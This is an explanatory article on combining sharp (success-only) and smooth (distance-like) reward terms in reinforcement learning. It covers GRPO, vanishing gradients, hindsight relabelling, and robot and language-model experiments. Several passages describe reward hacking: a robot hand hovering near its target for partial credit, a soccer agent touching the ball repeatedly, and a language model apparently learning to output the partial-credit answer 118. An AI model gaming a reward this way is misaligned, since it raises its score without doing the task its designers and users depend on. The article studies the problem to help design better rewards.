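# Reward functions that combine sharp and smooth terms in reinforcement learning

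## Rewards, policies, and the two kinds of reward term

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a physics simulator, a board game or a conversation, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Someone has to write the formula that computes the reward, but doesn't have to show the agent the correct action. Engineers train robots this way, and increasingly language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues date the first large-scale use on language models to 2022 and consider the method central to their training now (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

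A reward function often adds several terms together. Some give a reward only when the agent reaches the goal, while others give more the closer it gets. The choice and mix of terms affect how fast the agent learns and how it fails.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

Suppose a robot hand must reach a target on a table. At each step, the hand is in a state (the positions of its joints and the target) and takes an action (a command to its motors). The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems, it is a neural network that usually outputs probabilities for many actions rather than a single action. An episode is one full attempt.

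The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2025) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching a reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

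The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows its policy. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of five cells, where the episode ends at either end and only reaching the bottom cell earns a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9, the step down into the bottom cell is worth 1 to an agent that acts optimally, the step before it is worth 0.9, and the one before that 0.81, so the values rise towards the goal even though only the last step is rewarded. With γ = 1 the values no longer rise. From the middle cell, moving up and moving down are both worth 1, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. A learning agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it has no experience of the reward until it has reached the bottom cell by chance at least once.

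Many algorithms work on the policy directly, by policy gradient. They estimate in which direction to change the network's weights so that the expected return J goes up:

∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the return after that action minus the return the policy usually gets from that state. The update makes actions that turned out better than usual more likely and the others less likely.

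The algorithm never differentiates the reward function. It needs only one number for each attempt, so a pass/fail check can serve as a reward. But if every attempt earns the same reward, no action looks better than any other and the gradient vanishes.

The numbers can differ only if the agent tries different things, which is called exploration. A simple method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. A language model explores by drawing each word at random from its own probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. The agent needs to explore enough to find the better option, but not so much that it keeps failing to use what it has already learned.

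All of this happens in training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the loop for language models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The training code repeatedly draws a prompt, lets the model answer, computes the reward, and updates the weights towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The loop produces a network that does not contain the reward function. A finished robot hand does not compute a bonus when it touches the target, and it would behave the same if somebody deleted the bonus from the code. But the effects of a mistake in the reward function remain after training, because they are in the weights.

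### Group-relative training

The same vocabulary applies to text with little change. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward typically comes once, at the end. Nearly everyone sets γ to 1, so every token in an answer has the same return, regardless of the answer's length. A smaller γ would give longer answers a smaller return, but Yang and colleagues describe this option as largely unexplored.

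That leaves the advantage, which requires some notion of the usual return. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets it by training a separate network to estimate the value function, typically about as large as the model it helps to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. For each question the model writes several answers, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value estimate. The advantage of answer i is

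Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and every token of the answer receives it. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, as *COPO* (2025) summarises the rule. The rest is close to PPO, with a cap on the size of each update and the same sort of penalty for drift. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question, on about 144,000 questions.

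Suppose a model writes eight answers and a verifier (a program that scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect) passes two of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct.

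If the verifier passes none of the eight, or all of them, every difference from the mean is zero and the question provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) points out that this is a problem for questions that are too easy as well as for those that are too hard. Some versions of the formula, such as the one in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the question still provides no signal.

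Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. If two of eight answers score 0.92 and the other six score 0.90, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the pass/fail example (ignoring the small constant). So under GRPO, a tiny difference in a graded score can change the weights as much as the difference between right and wrong.

### The reward is not the task

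A reward is a formula that stands in for the task a designer wants done, and the two can differ even before training begins. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a small vision-language model attempted 52,964 mathematics problems with images, eight times each. The training reward accepted answers only in a fixed format, and by that rule 3.5% were correct. When the same outputs were rescored for meaning, 43.4% were correct. Anyone who took the reward as a measure of the model's mathematical ability would have underestimated it by a factor of about twelve, and anyone who used it to pick out "hard" problems would have collected formatting failures.

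This gap between reward and task does no harm until training starts to exploit it. The result can be reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended task. Designers sometimes give up useful signals to avoid this risk. For the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, its developers used plain rules, such as matching the final answer or running the code. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they excluded reward models (networks that learn to give an answer a graded score) from that stage to prevent reward hacking.

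*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave a stricter definition of reward hacking, and the first formal one. It distinguishes the true reward from the imperfect proxy that the agent maximises, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, so a designer cannot have a useful proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable across all of those policies.

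"Poor performance" still needs a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. This definition is precise, but it leaves out a case that robot designers care about. A robot hand that learns to hover beside the target and collect partial reward is no worse than the flailing hand it started as, so it would not count as hacking against that baseline. It still counts in the broader sense, because its reward went up and the task did not get done.

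### Sharp and smooth

Writers on reinforcement learning mostly sort rewards into sparse and dense. Murphy gives two example rewards for an agent that must reach a goal state. The first is 1 if the state is the goal and 0 otherwise. The second is a similarity score between the state and the goal, which could be computed by comparing a camera image with a sentence that describes the goal. Murphy rightly calls the second reward dense, but the more basic difference between the two formulas is their shape.

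A *sharp term* is near zero for most outcomes and rises steeply in a small region around the goal. A success bonus is the standard example. A *smooth term* changes gradually over a wide range of outcomes, as a function of distance usually does. A reward function with at least one of each is a *hybrid reward*.

Both definitions describe a curve with the outcome on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis. "Small" and "wide" are best judged relative to the range of outcomes that the agent produces at the start. A rough test is to compare that range with the stretch over which the term climbs from 10% to 90% of its maximum. A bell curve one millimetre wide is smooth in the calculus sense, because it has derivatives of every order, but here it counts as extremely sharp for a hand half a metre away.

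Several other distinctions run across this one, and the literature often blurs them together.

*Sparse* and *dense* describe how often informative reward arrives, which depends on the policy as much as on the reward formula. Clay and colleagues rewarded language models for producing a particular film quote. A model with 8 billion parameters never produced it in 10,000 samples, but after some ordinary fine-tuning on the quote, it did so 42.8% of the time. Fine-tuning meant that the same sharp reward function was no longer sparse for this model.

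*Binary and continuous* describe which values the reward can take. The film-quote reward is sharp without being strictly binary: it pays 0 if the quote is missing and between 0.5 and 1 if it is there, with a deduction for surplus text. A binary reward, for its part, need not be sparse. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) one of two rewards pays 1 if an answer has at most 4,000 tokens and 0 if it is longer, with a ceiling of 8,000. Early in training many groups held both long and short answers, so this crude reward supplied frequent comparisons. It became sparse only late, when nearly every answer was short enough. (It is also not sharp, though its edge is as steep as can be, because it pays for half of all permitted lengths. Some terms are neither sharp nor smooth.)

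*Terminal* and *per-step* describe when the reward arrives. The hand can receive a distance reward at every step or once, when the episode ends, and the curve relating reward to distance is the same in both cases.

*Shaping* means adding reward terms to speed up the learning of a task that another term defines, so the reward r becomes r + F, where F is the shaping term. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball, and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, a particular form of F, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers often use smooth terms for shaping, but a shaping term can also be sharp. Yang and colleagues list correct formatting among the things that people shape for, and a format check either passes or fails. A smooth term can also define the whole task, as when the task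 is to keep a temperature near a set value and the term measures the error.

### Hard cases

*Edit distance to a target text.* Clay and colleagues also tried a graded reward for the film quote, based on the number D of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the target. The reward is max(0, 1 − D/n), where n is the length of the longer text. The quote, a line about life and a box of chocolates, has 68 characters in their spelling. For an answer with one wrong letter, the graded reward is 1 − 1/68, or 0.985, while the sharp reward is 0. An answer that leaves out the three words "a box of" still gets a graded reward of 0.87.

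The reward is smooth, since each correction raises it a little. It is also terminal, so within an answer it is as sparse as the pass/fail version. The model gets one number for the complete answer and none for single tokens, as Clay and colleagues note. They still call the reward dense, which is fair across answers because almost every answer gets a number that reflects how close it came.

Murphy gives −1 per step until success as the usual reward for shortest-path problems. It is also the standard reward in Mountain Car, an old test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to get over a hill. If sparse means zero for almost all states, this reward is dense, because the car receives −1 at every step. But the reward is the same wherever the car is, so it carries no information about which direction to go. If an attempt ends after 200 steps, for example,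 every failure returns −200, whether the car nearly reached the top or never left the bottom.

This happens because the reward is −1 at every position except the goal, where it is 0, so it is a sharp term shifted down by one. Once some attempts succeed, the reward favors faster ones, since an attempt that takes 120 steps returns more than one that takes 150. Until then, the frequency of the reward is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from it.

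If a reward term is the fraction of software tests passed, a program that passes 13 of 20 tests scores 0.65. The term rises in steps of 0.05, which are small enough that it is reasonable to treat it as smooth. With only two tests, it would not be. Tests can also fail together. If one missing bracket stops the program from running, all 20 fail, and adding that bracket takes the reward from 0 to 1. Whether the term is smooth therefore depends on the tests and the kind of mistake the model tends to make, and can't be determined from the formula alone. Many training set-ups avoid this issue by giving a reward only when every test passes. The sparse baseline in *FLARE* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a sharp term based only on the final pass or fail result for a whole software repository.

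### The hand at 50 centimetres

Now put numbers on the robot hand. It starts 50 cm from the target, and d is its distance from the target in centimetres. The sharp term pays 1 if d is at most 1 and 0 otherwise. The smooth term is

exp(−d²/σ²), with σ = 30 cm

The constant σ (sigma) is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the term falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. At d = σ, the term is 0.37.

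By the rough test above, the smooth term rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum between about 46 cm and 10 cm, which is most of the distance the hand travels. The sharp term makes its whole rise at a single point, 1 cm away. If σ were 1 cm instead of 30 cm, the bell curve would make the same 10% to 90% rise between 1.5 cm and 0.3 cm, and the same formula would be a sharp term for a hand that starts half a metre away.

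| Distance to target | Sharp term | Smooth term (σ = 30 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0 | 0.062 |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0.895 |
| 2 cm | 0 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.9997 |

As the hand moves from 50 cm to 10 cm from the target, the smooth term increases by 0.83 and the sharp term stays at 0. From 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the sharp term rises from 0 to 1, while the smooth term increases by only 0.004. The smooth term therefore helps guide the hand toward the target, and the sharp term indicates when it has arrived.

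## What a sharp term contributes, and why it is hard to learn from alone

If a designer keeps only the sharp term in the robot hand's reward, the formula matches the task almost exactly. But a hand that starts half a metre away may never receive the reward, and then it learns nothing.

### The case for the sharp term

A sharp term specifies the goal but not how to reach it. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated hand that has to rotate an object to a given orientation. Grasping the object properly first may work better than rotating it straight away, but a reward for reducing the error favours rotating it straight away. A sharp term that checks only the final orientation favours neither approach.

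The designer also needs to know less to write a sharp term than a smooth one. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) cite a brick-stacking robot whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms, which its designers had to weight carefully. Writing such a function requires knowing what good behaviour looks like, but checking whether the brick ended up on top is easy.

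A sharp term also gives a hit and a near miss clearly different rewards. Under the smooth term alone, stopping 2 cm short instead of 0.5 cm lowers the hand's reward by 0.004. If the agent receives that term only once, at the end of the episode, and the motor effort of a final correction carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent gets a higher total reward by stopping 2 cm short. Under the sharp term, the same correction adds 1 to the reward.

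The sharp term gives no reward away from the target, so an agent cannot collect partial credit by hovering nearby. The agent also loses no reward when an attempt fails. In trials with distance-based rewards, by contrast, Andrychowicz and colleagues saw some simulated arms learn not to touch the box, because a push in the wrong direction lowered their reward.

All of this assumes that the check itself is correct. And the same property that prevents hovering also makes learning hard.

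### How action noise turns a step into a slope

A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its edge, where the slope is undefined. Policy gradient methods can still learn from a step reward because the policy is random. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, the policy usually picks a mean action and adds Gaussian noise.

Take the simplest case, in which the action is a single number and the reward is 1 beyond some edge and 0 before it. Let m be the distance from the mean action to the edge and s the width (standard deviation) of the noise. The agent earns the reward when the noise carries the action further than m, so the expected reward is

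J = 1 − Φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the mean towards the edge reduces m by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to the mean μ is

dJ/dμ = exp(−m²/2s²) / (s√(2π))

The expected reward is therefore a smooth S-shaped curve even though the reward is a step. But the exponential makes it very flat a few noise widths away:

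| Distance to the edge (m/s) | Chance of reward | Gradient, relative to its value at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.000004 |

Researchers who study robot contact call this effect randomized smoothing. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses the same step function to show that averaging the derivative of the step over randomly sampled actions gives zero almost surely, although the derivative of the average reward is not zero. Policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses the rewards rather than their derivatives. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives this smoothing as a reason why reinforcement learning works on problems with abrupt contacts. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026)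 builds the smoothing into the problem definition by replacing the reward for an action with its average over Gaussian perturbations of that action.

More noise helps when the policy's mean is far from the target. For a given m, the gradient is largest when s equals m. But the same noise makes the agent miss once it has learned where to aim. Suppose a single action decides where the robot hand lands along a line, with the target 50 cm away and a tolerance of 1 cm either side. With noise of 10 cm, the hand hits about once in 3.2 million tries. With noise of 50 cm, it hits about once in 100, but it would still hit only 1.6% of the time with the policy's mean exactly on the target. Reducing the noise to 0.5 cm at that point would raise the hit rate to 95%. So the noise has to start large and shrink as the policy improves.

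Using a line makes the problem easier than it is. In three dimensions, the hand must also be in the right position sideways and vertically, so the 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in 775,000.

The gradient in the formula is an average over infinitely many tries, but a real run estimates it from a limited number. With a pure sharp term, a batch without a hit gives an estimate of zero, so in practice the tiny gradient becomes a long series of zero updates followed by one large update.

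### Waiting for the first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 1%, the average is 100 attempts, but 37% of runs will still have no success after 100 attempts, and it takes 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one.

In group-relative training, a group of N answers is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. The chance of that is

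1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

For N = 16, the chance that a group is mixed is 8% at p = 0.5% and 43% at p = 3.5%, so about 92% of groups provide no training signal at p = 0.5%. The formula is symmetrical, so the same share provides no signal when the model succeeds 99.5% of the time. Larger groups are mixed more often (27% of the time for N = 64 at p = 0.5%), but each of those needs four times as many answers, and the number of successes per answer stays the same.

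These figures apply to a single question. Using a model's average over a whole dataset overstates how often groups are mixed, because questions differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves 3.5% of the questions and never solves the rest averages 3.5%, but none of its groups are mixed.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps a little. A lone success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 0.94 if training only subtracted the mean, so the update from it is about four times larger. But successes are just as rare. For the model of Clay and colleagues that never produced the film quote in 10,000 samples, p is probably below 0.03%, and fewer than one group in 200 would be mixed.

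### Small reward differences, small gradients

Rare success is one way for rewards to be nearly equal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that near-equality stalls training whatever its cause. For a prompt x, let V be the model's expected reward and SD the standard deviation of the reward over the answers that the model might give. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

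‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · K · SD^(2/3)

L is the maximum length of an answer, and K measures how strongly the network's raw token scores respond to changes in its weights. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a model can be stuck at a very low reward with almost no gradient.

The proof divides the possible answers into those whose reward lies within a distance c of the mean and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have a total probability of at most SD²/c², which limits their contribution to the gradient to 4LK·SD²/c². The other answers all earn nearly the same reward. Because a language model's token probabilities sum to 1, making one token more likely makes others less likely, so the reward these answers share cancels out and they contribute at most 2LK·c. Setting c = SD^(2/3) makes the two bounds 4LK·SD^(2/3) and 2LK·SD^(2/3), which add up to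 6LK·SD^(2/3).

The theorem's bound is loose for a pass/fail reward. Failures earn 0 and drop out of the gradient formula, so the gradient is at most 2LK·p, which is far below the theorem's bound when p is small. The theorem matters more for graded rewards. If all of a model's likely answers score between 0.30 and 0.31, the gradient is small even when some unlikely answer would score 0.9.

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base (small models by current standards). In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model answers questions about a passage. Before training, it often just continued the passage, and all its continuations scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning changed the reward more on prompts that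 had more spread at the start, with a correlation of 0.48 on NarrativeQA. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, the correlation was 0.05.

That result could also have come from a poor estimate of the gradient, if the model never sampled a good answer. To rule this out, they used classification tasks with so few labels that they could look up the reward of every label and compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels, partly chosen at random, and then rewarded a single label. Reinforcement learning had no difficulty when the network already favoured that label. Otherwise, it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient, while supervised training got there quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as 1/SD² for reinforcement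 learning and at most as ln(1/SD) for supervised training. For an SD of 0.01, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constants.

On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. The obvious fixes (a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness) all did worse, reaching 0.080 at best. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. Shortening the supervised phase to 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps still gave 96% of the full version's reward. Supervised training also teaches the task directly, so this improvement doesn't isolate the effect of reward spread. But the reward gained during the reinforcement learning phase itself also grew, by a factor of roughly 5 to 18.

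### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose the correct order of three answers, from worst to best, is A, B, C. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is perfectly accurate. One that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 ranks B and C in the wrong order, but it separates A from the other two far more clearly.

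Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model of the perfectly accurate kind can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce fast improvement in the true reward. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. (The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every answer.)

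They also tested it on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the answers less. On a common scale, the compressed version had a variance of 0.111 and ranked all of the model's own answer pairs correctly. The five imitations had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked between 59% and 66% of the pairs correctly. Training on the compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate imitations. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imitations worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256.

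After one epoch, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative figure is partly due to the compressed reward model, which was built to be accurate but slow to learn from, and the calculation used only a handful of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The advantage of the inaccurate models does not last, because in longer runs the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as reward hacking sets in. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are too often wrong. In a test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but this did not carry over to the true reward.

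These experiments used RLOO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would presumably correct for part of the disadvantage of a compressed reward scale. The division would not help with a sharp reward that the model never receives.

If a model passes with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail reward is p(1 − p). This is zero for a model that always fails and highest, at 0.25, for one that succeeds half the time, so the same verifier can train one model well and another hardly at all. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this using two maximally sharp rewards, each of which gives one answer a high score and all others the same low score. Each reward works for models that already produce its high-scoring answer with reasonable probability, and fails for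 models that almost never produce it.

### Turning failures into successes

One option when success is too rare is hindsight experience replay (HER), which changes what counts as success after the fact. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

For this to work, the policy has to take the goal as an input, so that one network can aim at many targets. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent actually reached, such as the place where the box ended up. It recomputes the rewards for the substitute goal, and some steps now count as successes. The agent learns to reach places it has reached by accident, and gradually learns to reach the places it was asked to reach. The learning algorithm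 must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose.

In one toy problem, the agent sees a row of switches and must match a random target pattern by flipping one switch per step. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until the patterns match. With 40 switches there are about a trillion possible patterns. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 switches, and the same algorithm with HER solved it for up to 50.

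The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was within a fixed distance of the target. A standard actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value, solved none of the tasks. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly. In the pick-and-place task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, though this later turned out to be unnecessary if some targets were on the table. The trained pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a physical robot, and in all 5 after it was retrained with 1 cm of noise in the observations.

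They also tried several distance-based rewards in place of the sharp one, and all of them failed on every task, with or without HER. They suggest that the distance rewards were a poor match for the success test, which checked only whether the object was within the tolerance at the end, and that they penalized clumsy early attempts, which produced the arms that would not touch the box. These rewards were simple formulas, though, and the paper notes that successful distance-based rewards for hard manipulation tasks tend to be more complicated.

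Plappert and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later on a larger set of tasks, some with the same type of arm and others with a 24-joint hand that had to turn a block, an egg or a pen. This time HER did learn from distance rewards, but it did better with sharp ones, by a clear margin on the hand. Without HER, the distance reward was typically easier to learn from. So the advantage of the sharp reward in these experiments depends on relabelling, which supplies successes the agent would otherwise lack.

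Their explanation is partly the bias towards direct routes and partly what the critic has to learn. With a distance reward, the critic has to fit a complicated function of positions and rotations, whereas with a sharp reward it only has to distinguish success from failure. They offered this as a belief and did not test it. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) provides the nearest later evidence. It found that dense rewards complicate the critic's learning when one system trains on many tasks at once. But it attributes the difficulty to reward distributions and gradient sizes that vary from task to task.

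Relabelling could mislead an agent if one action sends it to a random place and ends the episode, because in hindsight that action always looks like a perfect way to reach wherever the agent landed. Plappert and colleagues describe this failure but had not seen it in practice. HER also needs tasks in which a failure at one goal is a success at another useful goal. This comes naturally when the goals are positions on a table, but much less so in mathematics, where a wrong answer to one question is rarely the right answer to another worth asking.

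Narrow targets can remain difficult even with HER. Szép, Lauenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform*, used it to train a simulated six-jointed arm to reach a cylinder in a single movement. The arm learned well with tolerances of 15 and 10 cm but hardly at all with 5 cm. They used their own implementation and attribute part of the problem to the underlying algorithm, so the exact threshold means little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, gradually extended the range of training goals outwards from what the robot could already do, and reported higher success rates from less data than existing methods.

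### Charging for time

A sharp reward sometimes works without relabelling. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the minimum-time reward, the −1 per step familiar from Mountain Car. If the agent runs out of time, the robot returns to a new starting position, but the goal and the running total carry over, so the agent gains nothing by giving up. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per reset, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds after 25 steps has a return of −385.

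One study compared a minimum-time reward with two alternatives on a simulated two-jointed arm, with 30 training runs for each reward. The first alternative gave +1 for every step inside the target and nothing elsewhere. The second was a hybrid that also gave +1 inside the target but subtracted the distance to the target everywhere else. Policies learned fastest with the hybrid reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But once trained, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard version, they even scored higher on the hybrid reward than the policies trained with it.

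Most of the minimum-time reward's gain probably came from its time penalty and the requirement to stop, rather than from leaving out the distance term. A minimum-time episode ended only when the arm reached the target and had almost stopped moving, while the other two rewards had no such condition. The plain +1 reward is just as sharp as minimum-time, but its policies were about as good as the hybrid's or slightly better.

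The same researchers then trained four physical robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward. Training took 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot time, not counting resets. On the two arms where they compared the two rewards, these policies were slightly faster than ones trained with a smooth reward based on the image.

They had checked beforehand that success would not be too rare. Their rule of thumb was that an untrained policy making random movements should reach the goal at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. The time limit affects this number. On one arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, and a limit of 30 seconds gave 8. With the 3-second limit, roughly one random attempt in twenty succeeded. On a small wheeled robot, about one in four did. The rewards were sharp, but the targets were not especially hard to hit. The check takes between 13 and 33 minutes on such robots, so an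 engineer can find out before training whether a sharp reward has a chance of working alone.

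## What a smooth term contributes, and where it misleads

Suppose the untrained robot hand makes a batch of attempts from 50 cm away, and some end 45 cm from the target while others end at 55 cm. The sharp term is 0 for all of them. The smooth term, with σ = 30 cm as before, gives 0.105 at 45 cm and 0.035 at 55 cm, so training can make the closer attempts more likely before the hand has touched the target. The next batch starts from a slightly better policy.

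The main benefit of a smooth term is that it gives different rewards to outcomes the agent already produces. But the designer has to guess what counts as progress, and the guess can be wrong. The reward curve can also go flat where the agent needs a slope to learn from.

### A film quote and an equation

Clay and colleagues tested this benefit by varying how often a language model gave the right answer before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on the right answer to raise the rate, and fine-tuned others in the opposite direction until they practically never gave the right answer. Then they trained each copy with either a sharp reward or a graded one.

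One task was the film quote, with edit distance as the graded reward. The other was a problem from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

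For this problem the graded reward came from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer. A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each answer for five steps:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds how x and y are related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs for one factor | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the pair counted twice | 0.25 |

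The rewards for the steps added up to 0.6. Later steps earned more so that the model would not learn to complete only the easy early ones. A final answer of 117 earned 1 and a final answer of 118 earned 0.6, whatever the working. The model lost reward for repeating itself without making progress and for leaving out the required answer format.

The results below show how often each model gave the right answer. The Qwen models are open language models from Alibaba, and the number before the B is each model's size in billions of parameters.

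| Task and model | Starting rate | Before | After sharp reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, Qwen2.5-7B | raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Equation, Qwen2.5-7B | unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Equation, Qwen2.5-7B | suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | raised | 14.0% | 98.7% | lower than with sharp |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | unmodified | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
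| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | unmodified | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | raised | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The graded reward greatly helped models that succeeded occasionally. On the equation, the unmodified model ended slightly ahead of the copy fine-tuned on the answer, and some of its solutions used valid methods that differed from the one in the fine-tuning data.

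In the table, the graded reward turned rare successes into common ones. But every model that started at 0%, in 10,000 samples of the quote or 128 samples of the equation, was still at 0% after training with either reward. These results support a weaker claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before.

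It is not obvious why a graded reward should fail when training starts with no successes, since it can guide learning without one. Part of the reason may be that edit distance scores are nearly flat for answers far from the target. The quote has 68 characters, so an answer of 680 characters needs at least 612 deletions and cannot score above 0.10. All long answers therefore get similar scores, whatever they contain.

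On the equation, the suppressed model's graded reward climbed to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at 0%. The researchers interpreted this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, but 0.6 is also exactly the reward for answering 118. The model seems more likely to have learned to give that answer, because a model that completes all five steps has already subtracted the double-counted pair and should arrive at 117.

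The edit-distance reward also did worse than the sharp reward for the 1.7B model that already knew the quote. Correcting the last wrong letter adds only 0.015 to that reward, and Clay and colleagues suggest this is too little incentive to get the quote exactly right. The 8B model reached 100% with both rewards, so the incentive is not always too small. The equation reward doesn't have this weakness because it jumps from 0.6 to 1 at the correct answer, which makes it a hybrid reward. The model that had seen the answer did as well with this hybrid as with the sharp reward alone.

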